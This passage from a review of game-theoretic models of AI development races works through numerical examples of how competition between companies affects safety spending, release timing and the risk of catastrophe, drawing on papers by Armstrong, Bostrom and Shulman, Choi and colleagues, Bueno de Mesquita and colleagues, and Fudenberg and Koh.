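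Carl Shulman replied to Barnett that a company facing rivals weighs only the danger it would add to what its rivals are already creating, and that it can gain a great deal by being slightly ahead. A company whose models are a few months behind may have to sell access to them at a loss while its competitors earn large profits. Some leaders also fear what a rival would do with so much power. Shulman says that OpenAI was founded in significant part because Elon Musk feared Google's leadership controlling AGI.

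An example with invented numbers shows when each of them is right. Suppose a company values winning at 100, surviving but losing at 60, and extinction at 0. The chance of extinction is 5% if every company is careful, and each company that hurries adds 2 percentage points. A company with no rival will win anyway, so it gets 95 on average by being careful and 93 by hurrying. It is therefore careful, as Barnett would predict.

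Now add an equally good rival. Each company has a 50% chance of winning if both are careful or both hurry, but if only one hurries, its chance rises to 60%. The average payoffs, with A's listed first, are:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 76.0, 76.0 | 70.7, 78.1 |
| A hurries | 78.1, 70.7 | 72.8, 72.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma even though each company fully accounts for the risk to itself, because a ten-point increase in its chance of winning outweighs a two-point increase in its chance of destruction.

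The outcome depends on how bad it is to lose. If surviving but losing were worth 95 instead of 60, because the winner's discoveries benefited everyone, both companies would be careful. With the other numbers unchanged, hurrying is the better choice only if losing is worth less than about 81. Barnett and Shulman therefore partly disagree about how much of the benefit goes to the winner.

Shulman adds that the danger can build up in small steps. Once both companies have hurried, the risk is 9%, and each can then choose to add a little more. If each further step adds two points of risk and offers the same ten points of advantage, the companies will keep taking steps until the risk reaches about 58%. This assumes that neither company looks ahead. Two companies that foresaw this outcome would have a strong reason to look for a way to stop.

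Barnett accepted that a small lead could mean the difference between bankruptcy and enormous profits, and that AI companies might take more risk because of it. But he doubted that the effect was large enough to make AI development much faster than would be best for society. He argued that if companies were racing against their will, they would lobby for rules that slowed everyone down, and in 2025 he knew of none that did. The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei in January 2026 are some evidence against him, though neither man was lobbying for a pause.

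In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) observes that four of the people who seem unable to resist the race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. This makes the race harder to explain by developers believing AI is safe. It also raises doubts about how helpless these four are, and Grace asks what exactly makes coordinating so hard for them. Shulman doesn't think most AI companies would want a permanent ban even without competition, but he thinks most leaders who expect to build AGI would want to take a year or two for safety work.

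### The two gaps

In the example with two companies, the risk of extinction would be 5% if they did what was best for them jointly, but competition raises it to 9%. This increase does not occur when a company has no rival.

The joint optimum can still be wrong for everyone else. Suppose the two companies could also delay together for a year of testing, which would cut the risk from 5% to 1%. The delay would cost each company 5 in lost revenue, so each would get 74.3 on average instead of 76, and they would choose not to delay. Suppose everyone else values a future with AI at 100, whichever company wins, and loses only 1 from the delay. They would get 98 with the extra testing and 95 without it. Counting everybody, the best level of risk is 1%. The joint optimum differs from what is best for society because the companies bear more of the cost of waiting than other people do.

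A monopoly isolates the gap between what is best for the companies jointly and what is best for society. In the example based on the model by Choi and colleagues, the company with a liability of 4 released its technology at the wrong time even though it had no rival to rush it. Choi and colleagues also find that competition can still make companies release too early when the right level of liability has aligned their joint interest with society's.

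The two gaps can also have opposite effects. When the harm was 8, the monopolist tested its product even though people would have been better off with immediate release, so some pressure from a rival might have improved the timing. In the extinction example, both gaps increase the risk, so a binding agreement between the two companies would lower it from 9% to 5%, but not to 1%.

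## Racing to be first by cutting safety

In the example of two evenly matched companies, each could only be careful or hurry. Real developers can cut safety by a little or a lot, and some start ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in *AI & Society* in 2016, presented the first formal model of this kind of race.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and *µ*, and it chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

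A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity, *e*, is how much worse off a team is when a rival wins than when it wins itself. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

In this model, the only drawback of safety is that it slows a team down. All of the danger therefore comes from competition, because a team with no rivals would choose full safety, and so would two teams that acted as one.

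### The simplest case

Suppose two teams are racing and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this is close to the real situation, because AI developers know what money and talent they have but not how hard powerful AI is to build or which approach will work. Both teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins half the time.

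Now suppose that team A lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. This changes the result only if A was going to lose by less than *ε*, which happens with probability *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to A and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es*. On average, A gains

(*ε*/*µ*) · *es*.

But A would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail. That costs it *ε*/2. A has no reason to change its safety in either direction when the gain equals the cost, which gives

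*s* = *µ* / (2*e*).

If this is greater than 1, both teams choose full safety. When *µ* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Because both teams cut safety equally, each still wins half the time. Each gets an average payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had been fully safe.

A higher *µ* makes the race safer because, when teams differ widely in capability, cutting safety a little rarely changes who wins. When *µ* is 2, both teams choose full safety.

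With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*). Where two teams would choose a safety of 1, five would choose only 0.4. Each of the five expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it seldom bears the risk from its own carelessness, but a small cut in safety is just as likely to turn a loss into a win as it is with two teams.

### What the teams know about each other

A team that knows its own capability, but not its rivals', can adjust its safety to match. Armstrong and colleagues find that a team with capability *x* chooses

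*s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble, because they probably can't win any other way, and strong teams are careful.

If all the capabilities are public, only the leader's advantage over the second team matters. Call it Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then get about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it accepted defeat. Overtaking is worthwhile if *es* is greater than Δ, so the highest safety the leader can afford is

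*s* = Δ/*e*.

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have gives the overall risk. The figures in the table come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
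| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team without this information can't tell whether cutting safety would help it win, so it mostly doesn't. Once a team learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a reason to take more risk.

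Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the case. The danger comes from close races when capabilities are public, and from winners with low capability when they are private. A weak team can win in the private case only if all the others are weak too. Adding teams makes that less likely, so it can sometimes make a race safer. When teams know only their own capability, with enmity at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

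Lower enmity reduces the risk or leaves it at zero, and enmity depends on both how much the teams dislike each other and what the loser gets. Bova, Müller and Harack use the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* to study a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the companies valued the donations as much as money they kept, a promise to give away half would cut an enmity of 1 to 0.5. With two teams, *µ* at 2 and public capabilities, the risk would fall from 42% to 23%. Bova and colleagues recognize that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

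In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a higher score only improves a team's chances. Luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting safety then improves a team's chances by less. Making capabilities public lets a team that is far behind see that racing is pointless, and when luck matters enough, this benefit outweighs the extra danger from close races. In the paper's main illustration, making capabilities public raises the risk only if a lead of 0.1 in the score gives a team more than about a 65% chance of winning.

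Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, so secrecy had made the race worse. But in 1957 the Soviet Union publicly showed that it was slightly ahead by launching the Sputnik satellite, and the United States hurried to catch up. These examples suggest that the effect of publicity depends on how far apart the rivals really are. They are weak evidence, though, because they were chosen to fit the theory, and the missile race was more about numbers than about skipping safety checks.

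### The same race in Jones's model

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the ideal level of risk is zero, whereas Jones's planner accepts some risk because AI makes people richer. Currie's draft bachelor's thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (February 2026), combines the two models. Two teams each choose how much AI to use, measured in years of running it, as in Jones's model. The leader starts with an advantage of Δ units, so the follower must use over Δ more units than the leader to win. The winner's choice sets growth and danger for both teams, and the loser consumes a fraction *b* less than the winner. Like Armstrong and colleagues, Currie calls this parameter enmity.

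With Jones's log utility, 10% growth and 1% hazard rate, a winner that uses *a* units of AI has a wellbeing of 6 + 0.1*a*, and the chance of survival is exp(−0.01*a*). Under Jones's stopping rule, the planner uses 40 units, which gives a wellbeing of 10 and a 67% chance of survival.

Suppose the loser's consumption is 30% lower and the lead is 1.8 units. Under log utility, losing 30% of consumption always lowers wellbeing by the same amount, −ln(0.7), or 0.357, so the follower gains that much by winning. To win, it has to add 1.8 units of AI, which multiplies the chance of survival by exp(−0.018), a reduction of about 1.78%. Its expected wellbeing falls by the same percentage.

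If the leader stops at the planner's 40 units, overtaking costs the follower 1.78% of 10, or 0.178, and gains it 0.357. The follower overtakes. To prevent this, the leader has to use more AI, until people are so rich that the follower won't risk its life for a larger share. That happens when

0.01784 · (6 + 0.1*a*) = 0.357.

Wellbeing then has to be about 20, so *a* is 139.9. The chance of survival is exp(−1.399), or 25%. (The draft cuts *a* to 139 and misprints the two survival rates as 0.25% and 0.67%.)

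The winner's expected wellbeing, which is its wellbeing multiplied by the chance of survival, is 4.9. It would have been 6.7 under the planner's choice and 6 with no AI, so even the winner would have been better off if nobody had built it.

A longer lead helps because it makes overtaking more dangerous. If the leader stops at the planner's 40 units, the follower still gains 0.357 by winning, but overtaking a lead of Δ brings an expected loss of (1 − exp(−0.01Δ)) · 10. This loss exceeds the gain once Δ is above 3.63, so a leader that far ahead can stop where the planner would and still win.

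| Leader's advantage | Units of AI used | Chance of survival | Winner's average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 338 | 3% | 1.4 |
| 1.8 | 140 | 25% | 4.9 |
| 2.7 | 74 | 48% | 6.4 |
| 3.7 or more | 40 | 67% | 6.7 |

The threshold of 3.63 depends on a simplification in Currie's draft, which counts the danger from the extra AI the follower uses to overtake but not the growth. This makes sense if the extra AI only brings the follower level with technology the leader already has. But Currie describes the winner of the race as getting growth from all the AI it uses. Including that growth raises AI use from 140 units to about 239 and lowers the chance of survival to 9%. A long enough lead still restores the planner's result, but it has to be about 29 units, roughly eight times as long. This is because, at the planner's optimum, the growth from a little more AI almost offsets the added risk,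 so the follower loses very little by overtaking.

This equilibrium is the safest of many, although Currie also describes it as unique. If the follower used 200 units and the leader used 198.2, the least it would need to win, neither would gain by changing its choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues' race with public capabilities has the same problem when enmity is below 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a reason to pick the safest equilibrium in that case. If luck plays any part in the race, there is only one equilibrium, and it approaches the safest one as the role of luck shrinks to zero.

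The size of the effect depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At 140 units, survivors would consume more than a million times as much as today, which is implausible. If the curvature *γ* is 2 instead of 1, the same calculation gives 12.7 units for the race and 4.5 for the planner, with extinction risks of 12% and 4%. The race is still slightly worse for the winner than no AI, but its risk of extinction is far lower than when *γ* is 1.

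Currie had little evidence for the other inputs. The model's lead has no clear real-world measure. For the loser's consumption, Currie notes that Japan's income per person had reached about 77% of the American level by 1980, despite its defeat in the Second World War. A government that fears conquest would expect to lose much more than 30%. A poorer follower is also harder to deter. If it starts with a quarter of the leader's consumption, the leader has to use about 14 more units of AI.

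More dangerous AI can make the race safer. At a hazard rate of 2%, Jones's planner would never switch AI on, but two rivals would use about 41 units, with a 44% chance of survival. Those odds are terrible, but they are better than the 25% at a hazard rate of 1%, because the greater danger makes the follower more afraid to overtake. At 4%, neither team uses AI at all. The danger deters the teams only if they know how large it is, so Currie thinks that making the risks better known could be especially valuable.

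In a second model, Currie lets each team spend money on both capability and safety. The leader can then discourage its rival by spending on capability, which makes overtaking more expensive, or on safety, which makes the rival less afraid of losing. The leader may spend more on both than a planner would, but the race is still riskier than the planner's choice, and AGI arrives sooner.

### When the loser's AI is dangerous too

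Armstrong and colleagues, like Currie, assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. This is reasonable if all the danger comes from the first powerful system and the other teams stop once it exists, but less so if teams run dangerous experiments along the way.

Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk as well as the winner's. With two teams, an enmity of 1, *µ* at 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, both teams choose full safety when only the winner's precautions matter. If both teams' precautions matter equally, each team's safety falls to 0.5 and the risk rises from 0% to 50%. A winning team now gets only half the benefit of its own precautions, and the rest of its protection depends on its rival's.

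In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs, any of which can cause a catastrophe that ruins them all. Each lab has reason to go too fast both because it wants to win the prize and because it counts only its own share of the harm its speed might do. Without a prize, Gan's labs would still go too fast, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model would choose full safety.

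As in his model of a single regulated lab, Gan assumes that going from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The rule that would be best for the labs jointly would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%.

Most of the gap in risk comes from the prize. Removing the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap, but the share depends on which cause Gan removes first, and the average over both orders is 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%. These figures only divide the gap in risk between the two causes. They can't show that labs would race this fast, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and chose the strength of the competition to match the assumed speed.

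*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) compares races in which only the winner can cause a disaster with races in which any developer can. In both, giving one developer a large enough advantage makes the outcome as safe as anyone could want, since that developer can win without cutting safety. A small advantage can make things worse. Jensen and colleagues also point out that safety doesn't always slow a company down. Few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but was unsafe, so for some products a company may have to be safe to win.

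### When teams can react

Each team in these models chooses once and cannot respond to what its rivals do. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the same result gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others. But teams that watch each other closely enough to do that could also reward a rival for being careful.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. After that, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. A player who always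 chose unsafe development faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group.

The researchers found no sign that people were more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, or that people's general attitude to risk predicted their choices, although they had expected both. Across 2,888 choices by 338 people, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. People who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. In the experiment, a setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

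Even so, the results suggest that one team's carelessness can spread to others, and that its caution might too. A team that chooses only once can use information about its rivals only to decide whether to gamble, not to reward them for restraint. Gan notes that in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, where firms can adjust their speed as they go, hidden capabilities make it harder to keep both firms to a safe pace. So secrecy may be more dangerous than openness when rivals can react to each other.

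## The number of competitors, their resources and the timing of release

An AI company has a limited supply of chips and researchers, so using more of them to build AGI sooner leaves fewer for making it safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between companies that each divide a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. A company that puts more into safety lowers the chance of "doom", but it delays AGI and is less likely to be first.

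Splitting the same total resources among more companies makes AGI arrive sooner and makes doom more likely. Companies expect to gain from AGI if there are fewer of them than a critical number, but above that number they expect to lose and race anyway. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number.

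### An example with shared doom

A simple invented model, whose formulas are not the paper's own, shows how these results can arise. Each of *n* companies has resources *R* and spends a share *f* of them on speed. It then reaches AGI at a rate of *Rf* per year, and its AGI causes doom with probability *f*. The winner gets a prize *V* if its AGI is safe. Doom costs every company *D*, whoever caused it. If companies discount the future at a rate *r*, company *i* expects a payoff of

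[*Rfᵢ*(1 − *fᵢ*)*V* − *D* · Σ*Rfⱼ*²] / (*r* + Σ*Rfⱼ*),

where the sums cover all the companies, including *i*. The top line is the company's average gain or loss per year from the possibility that somebody reaches AGI. The bottom line allows for discounting and for the race ending as soon as anyone wins.

No company gains by changing its own *f* when

*r*[*V* − 2*f*(*V* + *D*)] + *Rf*[(*n* − 1)(1 − *f*)*V* − *nf*(*V* + *D*)] = 0.

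The bracket after *r* reflects how much a company wants AGI to come soon. The bracket after *Rf* reflects the contest with its rivals. In this second bracket, (*n* − 1)(1 − *f*)*V* is the incentive to take the prize from *n* − 1 others, and the rest is the extra danger from the company's own haste. *D* doesn't reduce that incentive, because a rival's AGI would be just as dangerous.

Suppose *V* and *D* are both 100 and the discount rate is 5% a year. Together, the companies have enough resources to reach AGI at a rate of 0.6 a year if they spend nothing on safety, and each has an equal share.

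| Companies | Risk of doom | Average years until AGI | Average payoff per company when AGI arrives | Risk if every company's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | 12.2 | 73 | 10.9% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 7.6 | 17 | 21.2% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 6.7 | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.6% | 6.3 | −8 | 26.9% |
| 6 | 28.1% | 5.9 | −16 | 28.7% |

A single company hurries only because it is impatient. Competition adds a second reason, which is to reach AGI before its rivals, so companies move resources from safety to speed. As more companies compete, each one's chance of winning shrinks, but its exposure to doom does not. With more than three companies, the average payoff from AGI is negative.

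With six companies, each still races despite an expected payoff of −12 after discounting. If one dropped out and the other five carried on as before, it would expect −21, because it would give up its chance at the prize and still face doom from the others. Each would get 0 if nobody ever built AGI. Dziuda gives the same reason for racing in an article by the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), saying that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Her co-author Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may support regulation because industry-wide rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

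The companies in this example still respond to how much they would lose from a catastrophe. If each of the six would lose 200 from doom instead of 100, each would spend more on making its own AGI safe, and the risk would fall from 28% to 20%. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, however, players choose only when to deploy. Every player bears the loss from a catastrophe no matter who deploys, so the loss cancels out of the timing decision and does not deter anyone from deploying.

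The effect of extra resources on safety depends on whether companies want AGI to come soon. When there are only one or two companies, they do, and they dislike the delay that safety work causes. Extra resources shorten that delay, so the companies can invest more in safety. When there are four or more, they would rather AGI came later, so the delay gives them another reason to invest in safety. Extra resources weaken that reason, because rivals will develop AGI soon anyway.

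The effect disappears at exactly three companies because, at that number, wanting AGI soon and competing with rivals lead a company to the same choice of *f*. In this example the critical number is 2 + *V*/*D*, whatever the companies' resources. The exact match also requires risk to depend on the share of its resources that a company spends on speed. If risk depended instead on the absolute amount spent on safety, extra resources would still lower it at the critical number and would start to raise it only at a higher number of companies.

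Nobody knows which side of the critical number the AI industry is on. If a company's loss from doom were only a tenth of the prize's value, the critical number here would be 12, which is more than the number of companies near the front. If the loss were ten times the prize, two companies would expect a small gain and three would expect a loss. With two or more companies, the doubling in the table changes the risk by less than one percentage point, so the number of companies matters much more here than how well funded they are.

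Gan also finds that more labs make each one race harder, provided that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own fixed danger, each may do less research as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. Armstrong and colleagues' model is more hopeful, because extra teams sometimes made a disaster less likely by reducing the chance of a weak and reckless winner. That benefit can't arise in Gan's model, where all the labs are alike.

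### When to release

Choi and colleagues find that competition can also make companies too slow. They add a second company to their two-period model, in which a company either releases its technology immediately or tests it first.

AI companies use similar methods, so two rivals' technologies may well have the same flaws. In the model, the two technologies are therefore more likely to be both safe or both unsafe than if their risks were independent. When a company releases its technology, its rival learns whether that technology is safe, but test results stay private.

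If both companies are selling, they normally split the market. But a company that releases a safe technology first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect this: users' data helps the company improve its model, a better model speeds up the company's research, and customers find it costly to switch.

Here is one case worked out from their formulas. A company with the whole market earns 100 in each period if its technology is safe, and pays 100 in liability if it isn't. Companies that share the market share the profit or the liability. The two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, the first company to release keeps 80% of the market, and testing catches 90% of unsafe technologies. If the chance that the technologies are unsafe is 57%, the average payoffs, with A's listed first, are:

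| | B releases now | B tests first |
|---|---|---|
| A releases now | 14.5, 14.5 | 20.4, 8.6 |
| A tests first | 8.6, 20.4 | 16.1, 16.1 |

If A and B both release now, each has a 43% chance of earning 50 in each period and a 57% chance of losing 50, for an expected payoff of 14.5. If A releases alone, it has a 43% chance of earning 100 in the first period and 80 in the second, and a 57% chance of losing the full 100, for an expected payoff of 20.4. B then sees what happened and enters only if the technology is safe, so it never loses anything, but it gets only a fifth of the market for one period.

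Each company does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both tested instead. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Choi and colleagues call it a race to the bottom.

Raising the chance of danger slightly, to 60%, changes the game. Releasing now is still better if the rival does (10 instead of 8), but testing is better if the rival tests (14.3 instead of 12). The companies are in a trust dilemma, where fear of missing out could push both into a release that neither wants. Above about 62%, both test, and below about 55%, both release immediately. In each case, the outcome is the best one for them jointly.

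### When each waits for the other

Suppose now that testing catches only 75% of unsafe technologies and the chance of danger is 63%. The market works as before.

| | B releases now | B tests first |
|---|---|---|
| A releases now | 5.5, 5.5 | 3.6, 7.4 |
| A tests first | 7.4, 3.6 | 4.7, 4.7 |

Testing is now better for each company whatever the other does, so both test and end up with 4.7 when they could have had 5.5. With a weaker test, the surest way to learn whether the technology is safe is to release it, but each company would rather the other released first, so neither does. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in reverse, in which individual incentives make both companies too cautious.

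One release would be enough to fix this. The companies' total payoff is 11 whether one or both of them release, because the technologies have the same outcome and nobody learns anything from a second release. But the company that released first would get only 3.6 of the 11, so it would want the other to pay it to do so.

Choi and colleagues also map the possible outcomes when the two technologies are only partly alike. They set liability equal to one period's monopoly profit and weight the two periods equally, as in the examples above.

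| Chance that a technology is unsafe | What competition can do, compared with the joint optimum |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Nothing: both release now, which is best for them jointly |
| 50–67% | Cause premature release if the first mover's advantage is large, or too little release if it is small |
| 67–73% | Cause too little release, whatever the first mover's advantage |
| Above 73% | Nothing: both wait, which is best for them jointly |

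At a 60% chance of danger, for example, premature release is possible if the first company keeps more than three-quarters of the market, and too little release is possible if it keeps less. Whether either occurs also depends on how good the tests are and how similar the technologies are. The table assumes that companies avoid the trust dilemma's worse equilibrium whenever a better one exists. If fear of missing out can drive them into the worse one, premature release becomes possible in many more cases, including some where the table shows too little release.

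Similar technologies can make either problem worse. They raise the chance that both products turn out safe and compete, which makes a head start more valuable. They also make a rival's experience more informative, which makes waiting more valuable. When a company can learn more from its own test than from its rival's record, it has little to learn by waiting, and a rival's release makes it more eager to release too.

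Companies may wait too long even if their technologies have nothing in common. When the danger is above 50% and a head start is worth little, a company can hope that its rival will release, fail and leave it the whole market.

"Too slow" here means slower than the companies would choose together, which may not be too slow for society. Suppose consumers gain as much from a safe technology as the companies earn. In the example where each company waits for the other, immediate release is best for society only if the harm from an unsafe technology is below about 209. If the harm were 1,000 and the companies bore only 100 of it, their reluctance to go first would protect everyone else. In the race to the bottom, by contrast, with the same consumer benefits and a harm below about 186, people would be better off with the immediate release that the companies regret.

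Adding a competitor can move the timing of release closer to the planner's choice or further from it, whether too early or too late. Choi and colleagues show that if the potential harm is large enough and the two periods matter about equally, society does best when nobody releases in the first period. In that case, competition can make things worse only by speeding up release. There is more reason to worry about too little release when a product's harms are limited and reversible, as with a medical chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice.

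### Who bears the harm

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that doom harms every company, including those that stayed out of the race. In Choi and colleagues' model, only a company that releases an unsafe technology bears the loss. A rival that waited learns from the accident and may gain a monopoly.

This difference alone can reverse the results. Take the market with the better test and suppose the chance of danger is 75%. If companies pay only for accidents they cause, both test first, which is best for them jointly. If they instead split the cost of any accident equally, both release without testing. When its rival tests, a company expects to gain 7.5 by releasing and 5.4 by testing. When its rival releases, it expects to lose 12.5 by releasing too and 32.5 by testing. Each company therefore releases and expects to lose 12.5, so they race at a loss, as companies do above the critical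 number.

Sharing the harm also removes the companies' reason to wait. In the example with the weaker test, a company that waited while its rival released would expect to lose 24.1 instead of gaining 7.4, so both would release.

Human extinction would harm everyone and leave nobody to learn from the mistake, so it fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' assumption much better. Smaller accidents could still give companies a reason to let someone else go first, as long as the company that caused the damage bears most of it.

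### If companies could react

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model as a static race, meaning that each company divides its resources only once, so no company can slow down after seeing a rival do so.

The University of Chicago Harris School article reports one way around this. If a company could convincingly commit itself to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them could be better off. This also happens in the invented example. With two companies, each spends 21.9% of its resources on speed. If A could bind itself to 20%, B's best reply would be 21.5%. A's expected payoff would rise from 12.4 to 12.7, and B's to 14.2. The company that holds back gains less than the one that follows, and if A went as low as 10%, it would be worse off than before. Gan similarly finds that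 when one of the three labs in his model adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, the others slow only part of the way.

A commitment works before the race starts. A company that could watch its rival during the race could also stop and see whether the rival stops too. Fudenberg and Koh point out that questions of who can observe whom don't arise in a static race. In their own model, when the danger is high relative to the profits from continuing, a company wants to stop if and only if its rival does. Companies racing at a loss would all prefer that nobody raced, so this result is the most likely to change once companies can react to each other.

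Choi and colleagues let a company that waits react to what it learns from its rival's release, but only in the next period. The race to the bottom depends on that delay, because fast imitation would remove the reward for going first. In the example with a 57% chance of danger, suppose that B could see A release and follow on the same day. B would follow, since it would get 14.5 instead of 8.6. A would then get 14.5 from going first instead of 20.4, which is less than the 16.1 it would get if both tested.

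It does not help companies that are each waiting for the other to release. In the example with the weaker test, a company that saw its rival release would still choose to watch rather than follow, because watching yields 7.4 and following yields 5.5.

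## How far two rivals go before both stop

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that watch each other throughout the race. Both develop their technology at the same fixed speed. Each can stop at any time but cannot restart. A company that has stopped keeps selling what it has built, and its profit rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's.

A disaster would end both companies' profits for good. The hazard rate depends only on the level of the more advanced company, known as the frontier, and never falls as the frontier advances. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends once both companies stop. In effect, a disaster would occur if the leader reached some unknown level.

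### The ceiling and the floor

Suppose A is deciding whether to develop for a moment longer while B stays where it is. More development raises A's profit by some percentage and adds some chance of losing everything. A gains from continuing as long as the growth rate of its profit exceeds the hazard rate. The discount rate drops out, as it does in Jones's stopping rule.

The ceiling is the level at which neither of two tied companies would gain by continuing, even if the other stood still. Suppose companies A and B have both reached it. If A stops, B sees at once that A has stopped for good. Going further alone isn't worth the risk, so B stops too. A can therefore end the race by stopping. If A continues, B may keep up, which is even worse for A than continuing alone. So both stop, and the frontier doesn't pass the ceiling in any equilibrium. The argument also works for more than two companies,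 since each knows that if it stops, the rest will too.

The argument fails below the ceiling, because B would respond to A's stop by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh show that the ceiling is where a company would stop if it always wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop. It would count the customers it could win by getting ahead but overlook that its rival was advancing just as fast.

The floor is the level at which a company would stop if its rival never advanced. Fudenberg and Koh call this company a monopolist. They measure a company's incentive to advance as the percentage by which advancing raises its profit, and they assume that a rival's progress never weakens this incentive. The last company to stop therefore has at least as strong an incentive to continue as the monopolist had. The two companies also cannot plan to stop together below the floor, because either would do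 better by continuing alone. So in every equilibrium, the frontier ends up between the floor and the ceiling.

### A contest with numbers

In one of the paper's examples, the companies compete for shares of a prize. A company at level *x* with a rival at level *y* earns a profit proportional to

exp(*βx*) · exp(*θx*) / (exp(*θx*) + exp(*θy*)).

The first part is the prize, which grows at a rate *β* as the company advances. The rest is the company's share of the market. The steepness of the contest, *θ*, measures how much a lead increases that share. When *θ* is 1, a company that is one unit ahead gets 73% of the market. The hazard rate at a frontier of *t* is *λ*₀ · exp(*κt*).

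This example uses *β* = 0.3, *κ* = 0.4, *λ*₀ = 0.2 and *θ* = 1. These values are illustrative, not estimates, and a unit of time could be a month or a year. The ceiling below comes from Fudenberg and Koh's formula, and the other figures are new calculations from their model.

If the rival stands still, a company's profit grows at a rate of *β* plus *θ* times the rival's share. The more of the market the rival holds, the more there is to take. Two tied companies have half each, so the growth rate is 0.3 + 0.5, or 0.8. The ceiling is where the hazard rate catches up:

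0.8 = 0.2 · exp(0.4*t*), so *t* = ln(4)/0.4 = 3.47.

For the monopolist, the rival is stuck at zero and has a share of 1/(exp(*t*) + 1). The floor is therefore where

0.3 + 1/(exp(*t*) + 1) = 0.2 · exp(0.4*t*).

Both sides are about 0.43 when *t* is 1.91.

At the joint optimum, the companies advance together and stop together. Neither takes any customers from the other, so their profits grow only as fast as the prize:

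0.3 = 0.2 · exp(0.4*t*), so *t* = ln(1.5)/0.4 = 1.01.

Adding up the hazard along the way gives a probability of exp(−0.5 · (exp(0.4*t*) − 1)) of reaching *t* without a disaster. The last column of the table shows each company's expected total earnings if both stop at that level, with starting profit set to 1 and a discount rate of 10%.

| Where both stop | Level | Chance of disaster | Expected value to each company |
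|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0% | 10.0 |
| Joint optimum | 1.01 | 22% | 10.5 |
| Floor | 1.91 | 44% | 10.1 |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 78% | 7.3 |

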